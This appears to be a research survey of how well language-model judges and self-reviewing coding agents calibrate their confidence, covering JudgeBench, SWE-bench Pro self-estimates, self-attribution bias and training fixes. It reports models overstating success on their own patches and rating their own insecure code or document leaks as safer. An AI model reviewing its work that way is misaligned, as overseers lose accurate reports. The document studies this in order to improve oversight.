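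The other two ways of measuring confidence can't give a value below 0.5, because one uses the larger of two token probabilities and the other uses the majority's share of ten votes (assuming every run returns a verdict). A judge whose token probabilities were split evenly would therefore appear 25 points overconfident if it scored 25% under the strict rule. About 27 of Mistral-Nemo's 65 points of token-probability ECE were unavoidable given its score.

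There is also a complication with GPT-4o. It wrote all the answers, so its results show a model judging its own work.

### Answering questions is a different task

A test of newer models had more encouraging results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds. Some required picturing moving objects, some required exact arithmetic, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had effectively unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

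Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The five models that did worse than blind guessing scored between 0.191 and 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 and had a lower ECE than any model, but one volunteer is too few to establish how well people do.

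*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) discusses this test alongside studies of judges, but the models in the test only answered questions. When a model answers a question, its confidence is about its own reasoning, whereas a judge has to compare two finished arguments, and the wrong one may be persuasive.

A model can also be better at solving problems than at judging answers to them, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs of answers. Overall accuracy was similar on the two tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems and judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The strict scoring of judges probably explains some of the drop in coding. Even so, a model that is well calibrated about the programs it writes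 could be much too confident when it reviews someone else's.

The test in which Michael and colleagues had models rate supplied answers comes closer to judging. After the researchers removed unusable responses, 52% of the answers were true. The models' mean confidence that an answer was true ranged from 54% for OpenAI's o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 gave every true answer 100%, it must have given the false ones at least 91% on average, and an overseer that rated answers this way would accept almost anything. But the researchers told the models that the supplied answers were their own earlier ones and didn't ask them to reason first, so the result may not carry over to a judge that knows it is reading another model's work.

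### Harder cases

Michael and colleagues also measured how confidence changes with difficulty. They told models a person's sex and current age, asked them to guess the person's age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the true probabilities, so the researchers could make the question harder without changing its subject.

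When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave it a 34% chance of being right on average, but the true chance was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave it 80%, and the true chance was 92%. The true chance rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

Models marketed as reasoning models were much better at adjusting their confidence to difficulty. For each point of extra difficulty, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points in reasoning models and 0.73 points in ordinary chat models. A value near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Some of the reasoning models had apparently memorized the life tables, which makes their results look better than they should. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of memorization, and its figure was 0.18 on the questions where it showed none.

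Older models show the same pattern on school and university science. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right. The confidence of all three models tested changed less with difficulty than people's confidence does.

These results are about answering questions, but they fit the JudgeBench figures well. All 14 judges saw the same pairs, and average confidence stayed high almost regardless of how hard a judge found them. A judge is therefore most overconfident on work that is too hard for it. Because JudgeBench pairs were chosen to be difficult, the benchmark probably overstates how overconfident the same judges would be on everyday comparisons. They might well be underconfident on easy ones.

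### Scale, reasoning effort and newer models

Larger judges were better calibrated in the one family where Tian and colleagues tested three sizes. When the judges stated their confidence, the expected calibration error was 26 points for GPT-4.1, 33 for GPT-4.1-mini and 57 for GPT-4.1-nano. Most of that difference comes from accuracy, which was 63% for GPT-4.1, 56% for mini and 27% for nano.

More reasoning also makes judges more accurate. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% on JudgeBench with low reasoning effort, 77% with medium and 81% with high, but they didn't measure its confidence. When GPT-5 answered questions itself, its Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The difference between standard and high is within the variation between runs, so there is no sign that reasoning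 beyond standard effort improves calibration.

Newer models usually did better on the same questions, as these Brier scores show.

| Model line | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.191 | 0.149 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.251 | 0.183 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.213 | – | 0.103 |

A better Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the Brier score improved while ECE rose from 12 points to 14. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, had the worst Brier score, 0.367, and gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%. In the test with supplied answers, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60%. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model would have to measure calibration again.

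Comparisons between companies are less reliable. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unusable reply to 19% of the questions, and most refusals across all the models were about copyright. The researchers treated each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which counts as perfectly calibrated. A model that attempted the same question could be confidently wrong.

### Recent judges and their written critiques

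All the judges in Tian and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) is a more recent test of judges that check an answer step by step before giving a verdict. When these judges returned their verdicts in a structured data format, the token probabilities were typically above 0.999, so they were of little use for telling a doubtful verdict from a safe one.

For three small and medium-sized Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49, which means the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Rechecking only the least confident verdicts would have found fewer mistakes than rechecking the same number at random.

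There is less evidence on written critiques. Tian and colleagues' prompt asks for a verdict, then a confidence score, then a detailed explanation. A judge that doesn't reason beforehand therefore has to state its confidence before explaining what is wrong with the other answer, and it can't go back and change the score if writing the explanation reveals a problem. This may be one reason why the three most accurate judges, all reasoning models, were also the best calibrated.

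The study also checks only whether the judge picked the right answer. A judge that picks the right program because it imagined a bug in the other one still counts as correct. To measure a critic properly, researchers would need its confidence in each fault it reports and a way to check whether that fault is real. They would also need to know how often it misses faults in work it calls sound.

The explanations do seem to contain useful information. Tian and colleagues gave several judges' verdicts and explanations to another model to combine. They tried 12 models in that role, and ten had a lower ECE than when they judged alone. Qi and colleagues estimated confidence from a single judge's written checks, using signs such as whether the individual checks support the final verdict. For example, if a judge writes that an answer fails most of its requirements but passes it anyway, the verdict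 deserves less trust. On three public tests, this method had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. For the Qwen3.5 judges, the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.70, which is modest but better than chance.

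## What happens when a model reviews its own work?

Coding assistants often review their own changes before a person sees them, because a second request to the same model is cheap and easy. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* measures how well models can tell whether such changes will work. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of requests to fix or extend real software. The solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a patch (the set of changes) counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

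New agents running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code. Others read the record of the work at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, or read the finished patch. A last group also read the finished patch but was asked to look for bugs before giving a number. None could run the tests. Each started in a new conversation, so the patch was not presented as the reviewer's own.

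| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Mean estimate from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

When the models reviewed their finished patches, they overestimated their success by 38, 55 and 34 points. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful ones were below 0.3. In the standard review of finished patches, an overseer that accepted everything rated 0.7 or higher would have let through 72% of the failed patches.

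The Brier scores for estimates made before and after the work ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. A reviewer that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all of them.

### Did the estimates separate good patches from bad ones?

A reviewer with inflated confidence estimates could still be useful if it gave failing patches lower estimates than successful ones. The AUROC values show very little of this separation. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which the paper doesn't give for two of the Gemini results.

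| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the level expected by chance. All three models did slightly worse after reading the patch than before any work had started. The differences aren't statistically significant with 100 tasks, but it is surprising that the extra information didn't clearly help.

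The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option inside Chromium, the software underneath, and the agent couldn't look it up. After reading the patch, a reviewer called the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

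Confidence estimates made during the work fell as it went on in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's. But the drop was about as large when the work was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, and the two groups' average confidence stayed within five points of each other throughout. The size of the drop had a statistically significant relationship with the outcome only for Claude, whose confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on tasks it failed. An overseer that stopped work whenever confidence dropped sharply would have stopped slightly more of the good attempts than of the bad ones.

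Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17% three-quarters of the way through, below its real success rate, and 61% once the patch was finished. Much of the movement in both directions may occur because unfinished work has visible gaps, while a finished patch looks complete even if it is wrong.

### A plausible patch that failed

One of the tasks was to add an identifier to the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields the search fetches by default. A standard reviewer noted that the line matched the way the program handles similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct.

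A reviewer told to find problems followed the data one step further. After the search fetches its fields, another function builds the result the user receives. That function left out the new identifier, so the program would fetch the identifier but never return it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

The patch left a fault in code that it should have changed. The line it added was fine, so a reviewer who checked only whether the patch looked sensible had no reason to object.

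### Why did asking for bugs help?

Asking the models to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three when they reviewed finished patches. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52, since the reviewers took nearly twice as many steps.

Telling a model to look for bugs could improve its calibration in two ways. The model might find real faults, in which case its confidence should fall mostly for failing patches. Or the instruction might lower its confidence in all patches, which would also improve calibration because the original estimates were far too high.

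GPT became less confident regardless of whether the patch worked. Its confidence fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failing ones. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that those two did find some real faults. But the difference between successful and failing patches is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

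If GPT's confidence only shifts downwards, a simple formula can make the same correction with less compute. The researchers applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to observed success rates. They report that this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01.

That figure is probably too good. The researchers don't describe using separate tasks to fit the curve and to test it. If they used the same 100 for both, a result near zero is almost guaranteed. GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad, so the fitted curve would be nearly flat and would move most estimates close to 35%, the success rate on those same tasks.

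Rescaling would probably still beat the bug-finding prompt in a fair test, with the curve fitted on 50 tasks and tested on the other 50. The success rates of the two halves would typically differ by less than ten points, so the ECE should be well below 0.30. But rescaling wouldn't help anyone choose which patches to recheck.

Bug-finding prompts can also make reviewers reject good work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks. The models rejected more correct solutions when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. The longest prompt asked for the yes-or-no verdict first, so the additional requests apparently affected the verdict before the models had written an explanation or correction.

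Combining estimates involved a similar trade-off. Using the lower of the pre-work and post-work estimates improved calibration, with an ECE of 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude. Using the higher one worsened calibration but produced each model's best AUROC, 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude.

The three models also tended to be wrong together. Before starting work, they all predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Each model was predicting its own success, and 13% is lower than even Gemini's success rate, so a shared prediction probably counted as correct only if all three attempts turned out as predicted. That is a harder test than being right about a single patch. After looking for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between overconfident models is weak evidence that they are right. It is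 hard to tell how much of the improvement came from looking for bugs, because the second estimates were also made after the work instead of before it.

### Rating an action from earlier in the conversation

Self-review often starts with a follow-up question. The assistant writes a patch, and the user or an automatic script then asks in the same conversation whether the patch is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking this way changes the assistant's verdict.

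In one experiment, models rated the same action at different points in a conversation. In the baseline, the user's first message contained the action and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it within one reply. The action was the same in every version, so differences in quality or style couldn't explain differences in ratings.

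They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in several settings:

- Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them for correctness. The problems came from SWE-bench, an older relative of SWE-bench Pro, and the researchers kept ones that a weaker model had failed to solve.
- Models wrote patches for code that contained planted comments, supposedly from the project's maintainers, which encouraged insecure programming. The researchers kept only the patches that followed this bad advice, and asked the models how risky they were and whether to approve them.
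- Models rated the risk of actions on a computer, such as clicking a link in a suspicious email or forwarding a confidential document to an outsider.

On the correctness task, the baseline ratings separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. Ratings of failing patches rose, while those of passing patches changed much less, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't restore the separation.

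In one test with the planted comments, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own. In the document-forwarding scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reports that after researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

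Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch did not have this effect. When only the stated author changed and the format stayed at baseline, a model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

A reader of the researchers' online post about *Self-Attribution Bias* asked whether the effect came partly from the model seeing the same content twice. The comparisons between models count against this as the main explanation, because the bias was usually much weaker or absent when the researchers put another model's patch at the same point in the conversation. The model seems to respond to something about having produced the work, but the researchers haven't identified the mechanism.

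The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the 0.51 to 0.58 that newer models scored when reviewing finished SWE-bench Pro patches in a fresh conversation. The tasks were different, and the models in the SWE-bench experiment wrote each patch in a single pass, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot. A commenter on the post asked why the baseline ratings differed so little between strong and weak models' code, with GPT-5's patches apparently scoring below those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The fall in AUROC when the conversation changed is more informative than the near-perfect baseline, which probably wouldn't hold for harder work.

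### Why tests on fixed examples flatter a reviewer

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed collection of patches with known results, which they can reuse for every new model. But these patches come from people or other models, and the self-attribution bias is strongest when a model reviews its own work, so these tests mostly miss it.

Khullar and colleagues found that when a model reviewed its own patches, its AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. Both formats had an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's patches, matching the baseline.

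Suppose a reviewer model rates nearly all the failing patches in a fixed collection below 6, so the developer sets the cutoff for approval at 6. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher, every one that would have scored between 4 and 6 passes. The developer's test results still look excellent because the collection hasn't changed.

A test that uses prewritten work can even suggest the opposite bias. When the models rated prewritten essays for harmfulness, seven of the ten were harsher on an essay presented as their own. The bias towards leniency did appear in the computer-use scenarios, even though the actions in them were also prewritten. A developer who wants to know how a self-reviewing system will behave has to test it on work it has just produced, in the conversation format it will use.

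### Do models prefer their own work?

The SWE-bench Pro researchers also had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches in a small test of 25 cases. GPT appeared to favour its own patches, giving them an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also appeared to favour GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

But both models gave GPT's patches the higher estimates, and GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks (35% to 22%). GPT's apparent self-preference might partly be a correct judgement that its patches were better, and 25 cases are too few to tell. The reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches, so a preference for their own work can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

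Other apparent cases of self-preference have weakened under closer examination. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer, but it may be just as likely to vote for another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares these two likelihoods and reports that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

For code, much of the self-preference seems to be about style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time without being told who wrote which. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution about 64% of the time. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description of what the code does), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers put all the code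 into a uniform style, they found no significant self-preference.

These tests compare different pieces of work, so better quality or a familiar style can affect the result. The self-attribution experiments keep the work the same and change only where it appears. They can therefore detect a strong bias in models that show little preference for their own code in a fresh conversation.

### A fresh conversation or another reviewer

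To counter self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. This takes a little extra compute because the model has to process the material again. In the discussion of their post, they compared baseline ratings across models and found that models showed very little leniency towards their own patches when nothing in the conversation attributed the patches to them.

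But the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches were already working in a fresh conversation, and they still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. Moving the work to a new conversation removes one source of leniency, but it doesn't make mistakes easier for the reviewer to find.

Having a different model review the work doesn't reliably solve this problem either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review code written by themselves and by each other, without telling them which model had written it. Each wrong piece of code had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

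The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would therefore catch more mistakes but also block about half of the correct code. Every reviewer accepted correct code at most 15 percentage points more often than wrong code. For a yes-or-no verdict, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58 or less, close to the results for the older models on SWE-bench Pro.

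More effort helps model reviewers somewhat, but they still miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches in fresh conversations, with tools for running code. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Going from low to high effort reduced the share of wrong patches accepted from 67% to 45% for Opus, from 65% to 49% for Sonnet and from 78% to 51% for Haiku. Across all settings, the reviewers wrongly rejected only about 9% of the correct patches, so they were clearly better than chance at telling correct patches from wrong ones.

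For 32 of those 55 patches, the original request may not require what the failing test checks, so the patches may not be wrong. Without them, there is no longer evidence that high effort beats low effort. The same problem could affect the SWE-bench Pro results, since a reviewer can't be expected to predict an unstated requirement. But unfair tests would have to be very common to explain all of the overconfidence there. For GPT's average estimate of 73% to be accurate, 38 of its 65 failed patches would have to be correct.

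A reviewer needs evidence the author didn't have, and the author's own tests are often a poor source of it. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents submitted work once their own tests passed, although passing them barely reduced the chance of a hidden mistake. If a model misunderstands a request, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding. In their main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. When agents learned from an outside check that a request had failed and had one chance to repair the work, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Starting a fresh conversation without that feedback didn't help.

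Even a fairly weak reviewer can do well with decisive evidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied weaker models reviewing the work of stronger coding agents. When the reviewers received structured but unchecked evidence, they caught more faults but also rejected more good patches. With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both counts, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Those tests also define which patches are correct, so the reviewers only had to read the results properly. In ordinary use there are no official tests, so somebody has to write a check that is independent of the model being reviewed.

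## Why do models overstate how likely they are to be right, and can training correct it?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Token probabilities seem to become overconfident during post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for the options were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

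Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities because it penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerated probabilities raise the average penalty and training lowers them.

When models state their confidence as a number, some of their overconfidence is present before post-training begins. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been through pretraining only, for its confidence. It got 40% right on one set of questions, and its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 93%.

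### Reward models favour confident answers

Post-training usually includes preference training, in which the assistant learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model trained on people's choices. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used common-sense questions to compare two public models with their versions from before this training. The earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the later ones mostly stated values near the top of the scale.

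To test whether reward models were responsible, the researchers took pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, one better and one worse. They added a line to each answer stating a random confidence, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). The table shows how often two reward models preferred each option, and how the second behaved after they retrained it.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 reward model, retrained |
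|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer, no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same good answer | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same bad answer | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| Prefers the better answer when it has low confidence and the worse one has high | 41% | 48% | 69% |

A reward model is a kind of judge, and one added line made ArmoRM choose the worse answer most of the time. The bias was weaker in a third model, Tulu 2, which still chose the better answer 64% of the time in the last comparison.

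*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such biases to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and neither do Leng and colleagues. It is plausible, but reward models' training data rarely contains numerical confidences, so a reward model may simply treat "9 out of 10" as a good mark.

### Two changes to preference training

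Leng and colleagues' first change, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence levels. The model learns to reward high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. This needs no answer key, but it uses people's preferences as a stand-in for correctness.

The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets a score r for what remains, and compares that with a running average of recent scores, m. If the model stated confidence s, between 0 and 1, the final reward is

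r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average score is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones. But the formula doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Because the reward is linear in stated confidence, the model does best by stating 100% whenever the answer will probably score above average and 0% otherwise.

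The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that reasoned before answering, averaged over six tests. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on mean confidence.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC | Mean confidence, upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 58 | 35 | 0.57 | 93 |
| Ordinary preference training | 64 | 30 | 0.58 | 94 |
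| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 64 | 35 | 0.54 | 99 |
| Retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 66 | 26 | 0.57 | 92 |
| Adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 66 | 21 | 0.58 | 87 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence. The two runs used different reward models but the same prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence score. With the ordinary reward model, the assistant apparently learned to state almost complete confidence in everything. Replacing that reward model with the retrained one lowered both the assistant's stated confidence and its calibration error.

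But the bias can't explain most of the overconfidence in this model, because its stated confidence was already about 93% before preference training. Leng and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse. Across two models, six tests and two styles of prompt, ECE rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, often because accuracy improved.

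Neither change improved the average AUROC over ordinary preference training. The assistant stated lower confidence, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A version for direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model, did better. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reasoned first, average ECE fell from 33 points to 18, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary training on the same extra data, without the confidence term, brought ECE to 24 points and AUROC to 0.61, so the confidence term accounts for only part of the gain.

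### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way most tests score answers. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which beats the zero for abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and a guess on any of the others has a 20% chance of being right. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60. The model that always guesses scores 68 on average, and gives 32 wrong answers.

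They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t, the confidence target. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. With the target at 0.75, the model that always guesses would score 68 − 96 = −28, while the other model would still score 60. An overseer needs the same calculation when accepting good work gains 1 point and accepting bad work loses t/(1 − t) points.

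Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, a language model marks answers out of ten, and the researchers think "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing falsehoods. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models for at least some of the marking, which further encourages guessing if the grader sometimes accepts a convincing wrong answer.

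The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. A model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure, and an ordinary test would give it the same score as if it had claimed to be certain. The argument also explains little about a judge that has to choose between two answers and can't abstain.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward of one point for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55% of questions in a factual quiz and 28% in a test of expert science. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22% to 40% on the quiz and from 49% to 61% on the science test.

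With that reward, the model does best by abstaining whenever it isn't certain, since abstaining always earns the full point. The model still answered many questions it wasn't certain about, so it hadn't learned to exploit the reward fully. A smaller reward for abstaining is safer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is above *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on mathematics problems and reports that moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

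These experiments show that rewards can change how often a model guesses. Benchmark scoring is a plausible explanation for why developers produced models that guess, but this is harder to establish.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a model that always says it is 99% sure gets the same reward as an equally accurate one that reports its doubts.

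Damani and colleagues add a Brier term. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence q, the reward becomes

z − (q − z)²

A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

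As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance p. It is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs its correctness part because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic penalty from pretraining can cause the same problem, even with the correctness part kept. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right would then earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

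They tested this by training the Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table shows results on questions of the same kind and averages over six other tests, including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | Same kind: accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
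|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7 | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1 | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% on both sides of the table and its AUROC is no better than chance. Its calibration error still fell on the familiar questions because it got more of them right. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence made calibration worse.

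It is less clear why confidence rose when the reward did not depend on it. The rise must be a side effect of other changes in the model, and a tendency to stand by its first answer might contribute. The way the model was asked for its confidence explains only a little of the calibration error. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence reduced ECE from 37 points to 34 on familiar questions and from 46 to 39 on the others.

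The Brier term worked well on familiar questions but only partly on unfamiliar ones, where the error of 21 points was still large and the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. With the Brier term, ECE was 10 points on mathematics, down from 26 with the ordinary reward, and 25 points on other subjects, down from 49.

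### Models that almost never state low confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces. If it almost never states low confidence, training has few chances to reinforce low confidence, even when it would earn more reward. Wang and colleagues call the range of confidences a model states before this training its "confidence prior", and argue that a narrow prior limits what a Brier term in the reward can achieve.

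For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 confidence 98% of the time and 0.3 the other 2%. If the model makes eight attempts, which is the number per question in their experiments, there is an 85% chance that none of them states 0.3. The training signal for each confidence value is

π × (u − J)

where π is how often the model states that value, u is the expected Brier reward for stating it and J is the model's average Brier reward. Here the signal in favour of 0.3 is about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, it would be about 0.106, or 13 times stronger.

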